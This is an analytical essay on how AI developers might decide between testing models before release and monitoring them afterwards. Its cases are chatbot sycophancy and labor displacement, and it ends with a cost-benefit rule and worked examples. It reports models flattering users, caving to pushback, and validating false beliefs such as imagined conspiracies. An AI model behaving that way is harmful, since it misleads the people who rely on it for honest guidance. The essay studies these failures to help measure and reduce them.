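The researchers tested 17 models on 600 everyday topics. Rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B, a small older model, and the more capable models generally did better. But on Huang and colleagues' benchmark for flattery, dependence and similar behavior, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra failed more checks than Grok 4.7, although both are stronger on general benchmarks. Letting models reason for longer before answering did not help either.

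Some reversals are reasonable. Jiang and colleagues count every one as sycophancy because the topics have no correct answer and the user has given no argument. But if a man asks whether morning runs are a good idea and mentions that he hates running, his dislike is a reason to answer differently. Models reversed most often on education (39%) and on relationships and the workplace (32% each), and least often on the environment (7%). Jiang and colleagues suspect that models defer to the user when a choice sounds personal, and some of that deference is probably warranted.

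The test can also miss serious flattery. A model that called every business plan good, whatever the user thought of it, would score zero because it would never reverse its opinion. Measuring endorsement rates, as Cheng and colleagues did, would catch this model but requires human verdicts for comparison. A developer needs both kinds of test, plus some items on which agreement is correct, to avoid rewarding a model for contradicting everyone.

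### Long conversations and stored memory

Most tests stop after one reply or a few, but people may discuss a failing marriage or a business for weeks. Huang and colleagues collected 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one was not. Newer models given these conversations failed more often than they did on opening messages, but ranked in a similar order. Like tests with simulated users, short tests may therefore rank models correctly but get the failure rates wrong, in this case by underestimating them for regular users.

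In 2025 OpenAI said that storing information about a user in memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) later found that user profiles often increased agreement, although Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 were exceptions in parts of the study. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when they used a memory system to extract and store facts from the chat history than when they read the whole history. The extraction step contributed substantially to this increase. This may be because a short note, such as "user is excited about his café", leaves out the doubts the user also expressed.

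*PersistBench* (2026) describes a simple check, giving a model the same questions with and without its memories. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models compared, but a failure rate of about 30% remained. That figure may be too high, because the automated judge could see the memories in both conditions and may have marked a reply as sycophantic when it matched a belief the model had not been shown.

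A developer can reproduce some of this before release with invented users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses artificial personas to vary whether a stored profile matches the user and whether the earlier conversation was personal or analytical. A tester could similarly give the model six months of invented, enthusiastic conversations about the café. It is harder to reproduce the way a real user's history develops in response to the model, because a prepared history is fixed in advance.

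### Published results and launch decisions

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality and behavior as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on imperfect measurements or expert judgment, even if A/B results looked good. As written, this policy would have reversed the previous month's decision.

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a major release. Small updates can be released without one. OpenAI expected the April version to be a fairly subtle change and did not proactively announce it. The company has since said it will also describe the known limitations of incremental updates.

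Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is an example of how developers present sycophancy results. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, the company had it continue real conversations in which older models had flattered someone, as if the earlier replies were its own. This is a demanding test, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have written. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic adds that it has begun to track in its newer system cards whether Claude follows broader principles of good guidance, such as honesty and respect for the user's autonomy.

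A result like this shows that a model has improved on its predecessor, but not that the remaining rate is acceptable. Anthropic's report gives no rate at which the company would have held back Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's account sets no numerical limit. Neither describes a sycophancy result that blocked a launch, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update only after releasing it. Unless a developer publishes a limit in advance, outsiders have little way of knowing whether its sycophancy test can stop a launch or only records progress.

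### Detecting sycophancy in real conversations

A developer can search its conversation logs for flattery without relying on complaints or ratings. Jiang and colleagues tested whether software could recognize the narrow kind of sycophancy they studied from a single reply, without seeing the user's message. On average, the best detector ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models instructed to judge the replies scored only 54% to 59%.

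These detectors would produce many false alarms. If 9% of replies were sycophantic, and a detector caught 70% of them but also flagged 30% of the others, fewer than one in five of its warnings would be correct. The detector could still reveal a trend across millions of replies if its error rate stayed the same. But Jiang and colleagues found that detectors did worse on models that were not in their training data, so the error rate is likely to change when a new model comes out, which is when the developer most needs a reliable comparison.

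The task was harder than a developer's would be. The researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed obvious signs such as "I love your choice". A developer's monitor can also read the whole conversation. Anthropic's study analysed whole conversations, starting with a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one per user left about 639,000, and a classifier found that users had asked for personal guidance in roughly 38,000 of these, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. A Claude model then judged whether the chatbot had been willing to disagree, had kept its position under pressure and had praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

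By this measure, 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophancy. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The chatbot was twice as likely to be sycophantic if the user pushed back against its answer (18%, compared with 9%). Anthropic could not have learned any of this from approval ratings, and it used the finding about pushback to write training scenarios for its next models. It cannot say how much those scenarios contributed to the improvement in Opus 4.7, because other parts of the training changed too.

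The 9% figure depends on the judge's accuracy. Anthropic checked a small number of its decisions by hand, but the judge was itself a Claude model and may share some of the chatbot's standards for how much praise is deserved. It also had only the user's side of each quarrel. If a woman says that her partner lies to her and Claude agrees that he is treating her badly, nobody can tell from the transcript whether Claude is flattering her or is right.

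Sharma and colleagues looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found that 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the chatbot validated what the user already believed. In some, it agreed that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against the user. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like these. Large-scale monitoring is clearly better at finding cases this rare.

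The same study gives further evidence against relying on user approval. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were lower than average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a former partner a message it had drafted. Ratings can therefore help identify harm that users have recognized, but they can miss harm to users who are still deceived.

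As with manipulation, the logs contain little about what happens to users afterwards. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately and could count a harm only if the user mentioned it there, so they regard their figures for actual harm as a lower bound. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere, but the company could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. A man whose café failed 18 months after Claude praised his plan would have little reason to go back and report it.

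Anthropic suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance. That would reveal whether the café failed, but not how much the praise contributed. To estimate that, the company would have to randomly assign users to more and less flattering versions and follow both groups for a year or more, by which time it would probably have replaced both versions.

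## Who could act on a finding: labor displacement

The fourth criterion says that developers and governments should measure a harm while somebody can still act on the result. A developer that finds that its chatbot flatters people can retrain it. If the developer finds that its next model can do most of a trainee bookkeeper's work, the right response is much less obvious, because many customers want to buy that capability.

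Labor displacement here means jobs that disappear, or never open, because employers use AI for the work. Suppose an accounting firm that usually hires four trainees a year buys an AI subscription and hires three. Nobody is dismissed or complains, and the person who would have been the fourth trainee does not know the job might have existed.

### The argument for leaving displacement to monitoring

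The argument has four premises:

1. Job losses depend on how many firms adopt a model, what happens to prices and how firms reorganize their work, and a test before release cannot observe any of these.
2. No single release causes the losses.
3. Withholding one model would avert few of them, because customers would buy a rival's.
4. The main remedies, such as retraining and income support, belong to governments.

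If all four are true, a developer that measured displacement before a release could apparently do nothing useful with the result.

The first premise is mostly right. Suppose a tool multiplies each worker's output by $A$, prices fall in the same proportion, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by about $\varepsilon$%. Employment then changes by a factor of

$$A^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If output per worker, $A$, rises by a quarter, employment falls by about 11% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, stays the same when it is 1, and rises by 25% when it is 2. Higher productivity can therefore reduce or increase employment in an occupation, as *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) points out. Testing the model might help to estimate $A$, but $\varepsilon$ depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Cheaper tax returns, for example, would add little demand because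 few people want a second one.

Reorganization is just as hard to detect in a test. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing more long-term capacity for entry-level work. Half, chosen at random, read about standardized tasks, such as maintaining data, and the rest read about tasks that require judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a five-point scale, the second group rated themselves 0.54 points less likely to use AI instead of hiring someone. A model's effect on trainees therefore depends partly on the tasks their employers give them.

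AI's effect on hiring may also depend on how a firm's business is going. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was likely to fall again, 41.9% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Struggling firms differ in other ways, so falling revenue may not be the reason for the gap. Managers also may not do what they say they will. But although nobody can observe adoption before a release, a developer or a government could run a survey like this to ask employers what they plan, so the first premise is slightly too strong.

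The second premise fits the evidence so far. If one release had eliminated a great many jobs, employment would probably have fallen soon afterwards, but the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers widened gradually, over many releases. However, firms can take a year or more to change how many people they employ, so a gradual trend could hide the effect of one important model. Even if no single release has a large effect, a hundred that each eliminated 1,000 jobs would eliminate 100,000 in total, which is a reason to judge a developer's releases together.

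### What happens if one developer holds back

The argument depends most on the third premise, about rivals. Suppose a release would lead employers to cut 20,000 jobs, but those responsible for 17,000 of the cuts would buy a similar model elsewhere if the developer withheld its own. Withholding the model would then save 3,000 jobs, an avertable share of 15%. Flattery is different because a developer that retrains its chatbot to flatter less keeps most of its users, and they get better advice whatever its competitors do. If a developer withheld a model that replaces workers, many employers would look elsewhere because they want the labor savings.

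These numbers are invented, and the real share would vary a lot between releases. A developer with several close competitors might avert almost none of the losses, while one that was far ahead might avert nearly all of them until a rival caught up. If that took six months, 20,000 people would each keep their jobs for half a year longer, which is 10,000 years of employment. That would help them, although customers would also wait six months for cheaper services. A developer could roughly estimate the share from how many business customers switch to rivals when it raises prices or has a long outage.

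The premise also depends on the developer acting alone. If a regulator set the same limit for every company, customers in that country would have far fewer substitutes. So a prediction that one company's restraint would save few jobs is not an argument against a common rule, whose costs and benefits would need to be assessed separately.

Instead of withholding a model, a developer could also try to build tools that assist workers rather than replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some evidence that the difference matters. They used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which distinguish conversations where people hand over a task (automation) from those where they get help doing it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but did not show the same pattern in occupations where people mostly used Claude for help. When the analysis included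 both kinds of use, each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25.

A developer should be cautious about redesigning its products on this basis. How people use a model may depend more on the task than on the product's design, because a routine customer enquiry is easier to hand over completely than a negotiation. A chatbot designed to assist staff might still replace the person who used to answer those enquiries.

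The fourth premise is true of most remedies. A developer cannot run unemployment insurance or a national training scheme. Employers can do something, because they decide what trainees do. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will get experienced workers if AI takes over the tasks beginners used to learn from. Governments need time to prepare, and the developer is often the first to know what a new model can do. The premises are good reasons not to let a displacement test block a launch, but they are not reasons against running one and sending the results to people who can use them.

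### What a test can measure before release

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on professional work in 44 occupations, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary of the launch result, the AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time. Scores improved when the models reasoned for longer, had more context or worked within better supporting software, so a developer would have to report the set-up along with the score.

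*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead measures performance on complete freelance projects. A project is closer to what a client pays for, and an early mistake can ruin the finished work, so an AI system could do well on separate tasks and still fail at projects. Both benchmarks date from October 2025, and their launch scores are a poor guide to current models.

Even an up-to-date score would not forecast employment. Suppose a trainee takes four hours to prepare a set of accounts. With AI, a senior colleague spends an hour checking the model's draft, and if the draft is not good enough, the trainee prepares the accounts from scratch.

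| Drafts that pass the check | Average time per set of accounts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 hours | None |
| 50% | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 1.4 hours | 2.6 hours |

If the senior colleague's time costs twice as much as the trainee's, the firm saves no money until more than half of the drafts pass. A benchmark can estimate the pass rate, but it also needs to include the cost of checking. Patwardhan and colleagues partly address this by analyzing whether models with human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than experts alone. If the firm does save time, it still has to decide whether to take on more clients or fewer trainees.

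Benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI performance on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024. Yet in the payroll records, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations.

Task scores may still give governments an earlier warning than employment statistics. Developers can measure them before launch, while statistics can show an effect only after firms change their hiring and someone collects the records. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported their gap for young workers in August 2025. If a new model suddenly passed most checks in bookkeeping, a labor ministry could ask accounting firms about their hiring plans and review its training courses.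 Both steps are cheap, so a false alarm would do little damage. For this to work, developers would have to repeat the same tests at each major release and publish the results by occupation.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed monitoring comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. They followed the same firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by language models.

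Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations after ChatGPT's release, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young people's jobs in the exposed occupations disappeared. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

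The gap came from reduced hiring, as in the example of the missing fourth trainee. Separations, which include dismissals and resignations, fell at least as much among young workers in the most exposed occupations as among those in the least exposed. A government that tracked only layoffs would have missed the change.

The gap alone doesn't show that AI caused it. The next table compares employment growth for young workers in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records since 2018. Each row after the first adjusts for another difference between the occupations.

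| Difference taken into account | Shortfall in the most exposed fifth | Statistically significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | Yes |
| Work from home | 15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 points | No |
| All three | 8.0 points | No |

Accounting for education makes the most difference. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the first row overstates AI's effect. Or AI may be best at replacing the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The payroll records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

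There are other reasons for caution. Trends in more and less exposed occupations differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have estimated AI's effect.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work may explain much of what other researchers have attributed to AI. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach at a distance, so firms that let people work from home have a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs that can be done from home are also mostly the ones exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations by suitability for remote work and by exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.77, with software developers near the top of both and electricians near the bottom. A study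 that measured only exposure to AI could easily include the effect of remote work in its estimate of AI's effect.

The researchers analyzed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, and compared changes in junior hiring between occupations more and less exposed to AI and to remote work. When they considered the two factors separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Junior hiring also fell more where firms had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

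This result may not contradict the Stanford one, even though Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work and still found a gap of 15.2 points. The Stanford study counts young people in work at American firms up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measure juniors' share of new hires in four countries up to 2025. If AI began to affect hiring seriously only in 2026, Lambert and Schindler could not have detected it. They say they have not ruled out strong effects of AI on the labor market.

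The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the relative fall in junior hiring to early 2022, months before ChatGPT. The New York Fed also notes that unemployment among young people rose before AI spread widely. EPI's *Class of 2026* emphasizes another cause, a low rate of hiring across the economy, which would hurt first-time job seekers more than people who already have jobs.

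These causes may also reinforce one another. Forked Lightning argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could read, which made them easier to automate later. If so, some jobs disappeared only because remote work and automation both happened, and there is no single correct way to divide those losses between the two.

### Graduates, firms and the results since October

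Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effect on new graduates to show. The unemployment rate for recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

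This finding could be true even if there were a large gap in exposed occupations. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a café counts as employed. In the ADP records, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* recommends watching the share of all young people who have a job, because the unemployment rate leaves out those who have stopped looking. But that share would not show whether graduates were doing worse jobs than they had trained for.

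Studies of individual firms can suggest the opposite. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes research by Ramp and Revelio Labs on more than 21,000 American firms. Those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over the two years after they adopted it. But successful firms may have more money for both AI and new staff. They may also take customers from competitors that then employ fewer people, which a study of the adopters alone would miss.

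A survey that asks small-business owners whether AI has changed their workforce can miss hires they decided not to make, because an owner who skips a hire can truthfully report no change. This may partly explain why two recent surveys seem to disagree about jobs, though their samples also differ. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey, published in October, of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training program for small businesses. Of those who used AI, 84% said it had not changed their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 26% of AI users had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. They were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire as to have laid off a worker.

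Other results published since the start of October have not settled the matter. Rost and Stephany summarize an International Monetary Fund paper by Ando and colleagues, who found a relative decline in advertisements for AI-exposed occupations across 110 economies, but not a significantly greater one for junior jobs than for senior ones. They also cite work in Germany by Arntz and colleagues, who found a negative link between AI exposure and young people's employment that was not significant once they allowed for remote work and the recession. In Rost and Stephany's own survey, managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers too, though by less than their hiring of beginners. Monitoring only young people could miss any such reduction among experienced workers.

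### What the adoption figures can explain

AI can affect jobs only if firms use it, so adoption figures help check whether a claimed effect is plausible. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from Kent Applied, charts the answers. The share of all businesses saying yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026.

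Small firms lower the overall share of firms using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that by October 2026, average use across six surveys was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% among those with five to nine.

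Changes in the survey question make longer comparisons difficult. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI use in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to any business function. Willison shows that the share of the largest firms reporting AI use was around 12% in September 2025 under the old question and around 30% by February 2026 under the new one. Much of that increase probably came from the change in wording. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial intelligence. The new term may lead some businesses to answer differently even if their use of AI stays the same.

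The series also measures whether firms use AI, not how that use affects their staff. A company that writes one advertisement with a chatbot and a company that has automated its whole customer service department both answer yes. To measure the effect on staff, researchers would need to link the answers to each firm's payroll. Even then, because firms choose whether to adopt AI, those that do may differ from the rest in other ways that affect staffing.

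### From a finding to a response

Monitoring is the right way to measure displacement, because only monitoring can include the effects of adoption, prices and reorganization. On the 2026 evidence, though, it cannot show how many of the missing jobs are due to AI. A developer could help by giving a randomly chosen group of firms access to a new model several months before the others. Comparing the two groups' hiring would avoid selection bias, since firms would not choose when they got access. The comparison would still miss jobs lost at competitors and jobs created at new companies.

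The main ADP analysis follows a fixed set of surviving firms, so it leaves out new companies, which could be an important omission. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) separates existing firms from new entrants and uses data on American industries from 1978 to 1998 to explain why job losses appear before job creation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns when they allowed firms to enter and leave their sample, but they acknowledge that ADP's customers may not fully reflect new businesses. An early estimate could therefore be right about the jobs lost but too pessimistic about the eventual total number of jobs.

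Uncertainty about the cause matters more for some remedies than for others. If remote work is the main cause, firms could bring beginners into the office more often or train managers to supervise them remotely. Those steps would do little for people whose work AI had taken over. A temporary subsidy for hiring young workers, or income support for people between jobs, could help in either case, so governments can begin with measures like these before economists agree on the cause.

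Governments would have to prepare such measures in advance. Suppose payroll figures arrive three months late, a legislature takes a year to pass a subsidy, and the labor ministry needs nine months to set it up. Someone who failed to find a first job at 22 would be 24 when the help arrived. In the payroll study, the shortfall for young workers was 15% in the data to July 2025, published that August. By June 2026 it was 19%, so publishing the finding was not enough to stop the shortfall from growing.

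A legislature could shorten the delay by approving the money beforehand and authorizing the ministry to start the subsidy if the shortfall stayed above a set level for, say, two quarters. The level would be partly arbitrary, and some of the money would go to firms that would have hired anyway. The ministry would also need figures by occupation, and developers' test results could help it decide which occupations to check first.

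## Weighing the criteria against each other

Help that reaches young workers two years late is an example of a general problem with new technology that the British historian of science David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Many now call this Collingridge's dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, traces how later writers have used the idea.

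The technology becomes hard to control because people come to depend on it. An accounting firm that has hired no trainees for several years cannot quickly return to its old way of working, and the company selling it the AI subscription will resist any rule that threatens the sale.

Monitoring after release gives a developer evidence from real use, which laboratory tests can't provide, but by then the model may have harmed people and is harder to change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only once the systems were in wide use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite Collingridge in favor of testing early, because fixes are cheaper and more thorough when problems are found early. They accept that tests will miss some harms. For example,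 a public reporting system helped to reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation, and health authorities then changed their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

The dilemma has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that industrial democracies have controlled many risks well, especially where a new technology does harm in a familiar way. For example, a new kind of engine still gives off pollutants that chemists understand. Flattery by chatbots is partly similar. People knew what flatterers do long before chatbots existed, so a developer can look for it without waiting for complaints. The article finds control hardest where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, as job losses do, and where the technology itself is loosely defined, for which it gives AI as an example.

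Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think his successors have neglected. He advised keeping several options open and preferring technologies that are "insensitive to error", meaning that people can discover and correct a mistake quickly and that it does little damage in the meantime. Harms that a developer can leave to monitoring fit this description well.

### How the criteria conflict

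The four criteria often conflict. For example, manipulation in conversation arises in the model's behavior, and the developer can retrain the model. Both are reasons to test for it before release. But how often a model uses manipulative cues predicts little about whether users change their minds, which is a reason not to delay a release because of that frequency. Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing because usage records contain little about what users believe.

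Labor displacement arises in the wider economy, and one company's restraint may save few jobs. Both points favor monitoring. However, monitoring is slow: a gap for young workers took years to appear in payroll records.

Resolving these conflicts requires a common scale for the criteria, such as money. Counting how many criteria favor each stage would not resolve them, because one strong reason can outweigh three weak ones.

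### A rule for adding a test

Suppose that a developer will monitor its model in any case and is deciding whether to add a launch-blocking test. The decision depends on eight quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | Chance that the release has the harmful trait |
| $s$ | Detection rate: the share of harmful releases that the test flags |
| $f$ | False-alarm rate: the share of harmless releases that the test flags |
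| $c$ | Cost of the test |
| $D$ | Cost of holding a release to fix it, including lost revenue and the users' wait |
| $h$ | Harm per week if the release has the trait |
| $T$ | Response time in weeks |
| $a$ | Avertable share |

A harmful release does $hT$ of harm before the developer stops it, and holding it back would avert $ahT$ of that. If the developer held every release without testing, it would pay $D$ each time and avert $\pi ahT$ on average. Releasing is therefore the sensible default as long as

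$$\pi ahT < D$$

A test can improve on this default by catching a harmful release, which happens with probability $\pi s$ and gains $ahT - D$. But the developer always pays for the test, and with probability $(1-\pi)f$ it also holds a harmless release for nothing. The test is worth adding when

$$\pi s(ahT - D) > c + (1-\pi)fD$$

The rule accounts for prediction through $s$ and $f$, timely detection through $T$, and who can act through $a$. It has no term for where the harm arises, the only criterion in the simple proposal. Where the harm arises still matters indirectly, because a trait in one model's behavior is usually easier to test for and easier for one developer to remove.

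The rule also correctly rejects a worthless test, one that flags harmful and harmless releases equally often. In that case $s = f$, and the condition becomes $s(\pi ahT - D) > c$. The left side is negative whenever releasing is the sensible default, so the test fails the condition even if $c = 0$.

### Three worked cases

The numbers in these examples are invented. In each case, the chance of the harmful trait is 10% ($\pi = 0.1$), the harm is 100 a week, holding the release costs 50 and the test costs 2. One unit could be \$1 million. Releasing is the sensible default in every row.

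| Case | $s$ | $f$ | $a$ | $T$ | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, slow detection | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 24.5 | 6.5 | Add the test |
| Sycophancy, fast detection | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.5 | Rely on monitoring |
| Manipulation, better test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 11 | Add the test |
| Manipulation, weaker test | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 10.5 | 11 | Rely on monitoring |
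| Labor displacement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 100 | 3 | 11 | Rely on monitoring |

In the first row, holding a harmful release averts 400 of harm at a cost of 50, a gain of 350. A release is both harmful and caught by the test 7% of the time (10% × 70%), so the expected gain is 24.5. False alarms occur 9% of the time (90% × 10%) and cost 50 each, or 4.5 on average. The test costs 2.

**Response time** determines whether to test for sycophancy before release. The test is worth adding if monitoring would take more than ten days to stop the harm. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025 in less than a week, so by these numbers it could have relied on monitoring for that fault. But a steady level of flattery might go unnoticed for a month or more. The developer can't know beforehand how long a flattering release would take to stop, but it can use an average response time. If half of all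 flattering releases took one week to stop and half took four, the average would be 2.5 weeks and the expected gain from testing would be 14, more than twice the cost.

If monitoring would take more than five weeks, an untested release would do more than 50 units of harm on average, so the developer's default should change to holding and fixing every release unless a test clears it. Beyond about 13 weeks, even a clean test result is not enough to justify skipping the fix, because the test misses 30% of harmful releases. The developer would do better to treat every release as though it had the trait, or to find a better test.

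In the manipulation case, the test is worth adding only if it catches at least about 31% of harmful releases. Its actual detection rate is unknown because the studies of manipulation did not compare laboratory scores with harm after release. A developer that is unsure whether the rate is 30% or 40% could try to reduce false alarms instead. A clearer definition of false urgency, for instance, might lower the false-alarm rate from 20% to 15%. The expected cost would then be 8.75, and even a test with a 30% detection rate would be worth adding.

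The displacement case fails mainly because the test is uninformative. Its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both 20%, so an alarm is equally likely whether or not the release is harmful. The low avertable share matters less. The total harm over 100 weeks is 10,000, so 2% of it is 200, four times the cost of holding the release. With a test as accurate as the one for sycophancy, the gain would be 10.5 against a cost of 6.5. But if the avertable share were 0.5% or less, holding the release would cost at least as much as it averted, so no test could justify it.

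The rule covers only tests that can block a launch, so this result does not count against a job displacement test that a developer runs to warn a labor ministry.

### Releases that cannot be undone

The response time in these examples assumes that the developer can stop the harm by withdrawing the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can replace a bad version for everyone within a day or so. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights (the numbers learned in training), so anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, even if it removes the download.

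Publishing a model's weights can change the decision. Suppose researchers discover after a week that a model flatters its users. If the developer hosts the model, this is the fast case in the table, and monitoring is enough. But suppose the weights are public, and use of the flawed version falls by a quarter each week as people move to newer models. The weekly harm is 100, then 75, then about 56, and eventually totals 400. That equals four weeks of the full harm, so the developer should test before release.

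If use fell by only a tenth each week, the total harm would be 1,000. An untested release would then cause an average harm of 100, twice what would be lost by holding it. The developer should therefore not publish the weights without a clean test result.

Publishing weights also lets outsiders study the model and train the flattery out of it, which could reduce the harm. But they could equally train the flattery back in after the developer has removed it. A developer can avoid part of the problem by offering the model only through its own service for the first few weeks, while the model can still be withdrawn.

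Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examine reversibility in a formal model. In their model, a regulator should allow immediate full release if

$$u - \sigma_i^2 \ge (N + \chi)\sigma_e^2$$

Here $u$ is the value of the AI system to one user, $\sigma_i^2$ is the expected harm to that user, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the expected harm that each user causes to every person in a population of $N$. The term $\chi$ allows for harm to the developer. If the condition fails, the regulator should forbid the release if it is irreversible; if it is reversible, the regulator should order a trial with a limited number of users and then decide. A regulator could still require a closed trial before a developer published any weights.

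Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two earlier models with different implications for how quickly to release a technology. In Gans's model, people learn about the harms by using the technology, so releasing it faster can be worthwhile if the decision is reversible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information about a possible disaster arrives with time, so it can be better to wait. Diffuse harms probably fit Gans's model better, because a developer that waits will learn little about how its chatbot affects people. But Gans's argument does not cover open weights, because their release cannot be reversed.

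Even a hosted model can become expensive to withdraw, for example because other companies have built services on it. Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. If withdrawing a model costs $W$, catching the fault before release saves that cost too, and the expected gain from the test becomes

$$\pi s(ahT + W - D)$$

With a withdrawal cost of 50, the gain in the fast sycophancy case rises from 3.5 to 7, just above the expected cost of 6.5. Customers' dependence tends to grow over time, so a developer that expects slow detection should also expect a higher withdrawal cost.

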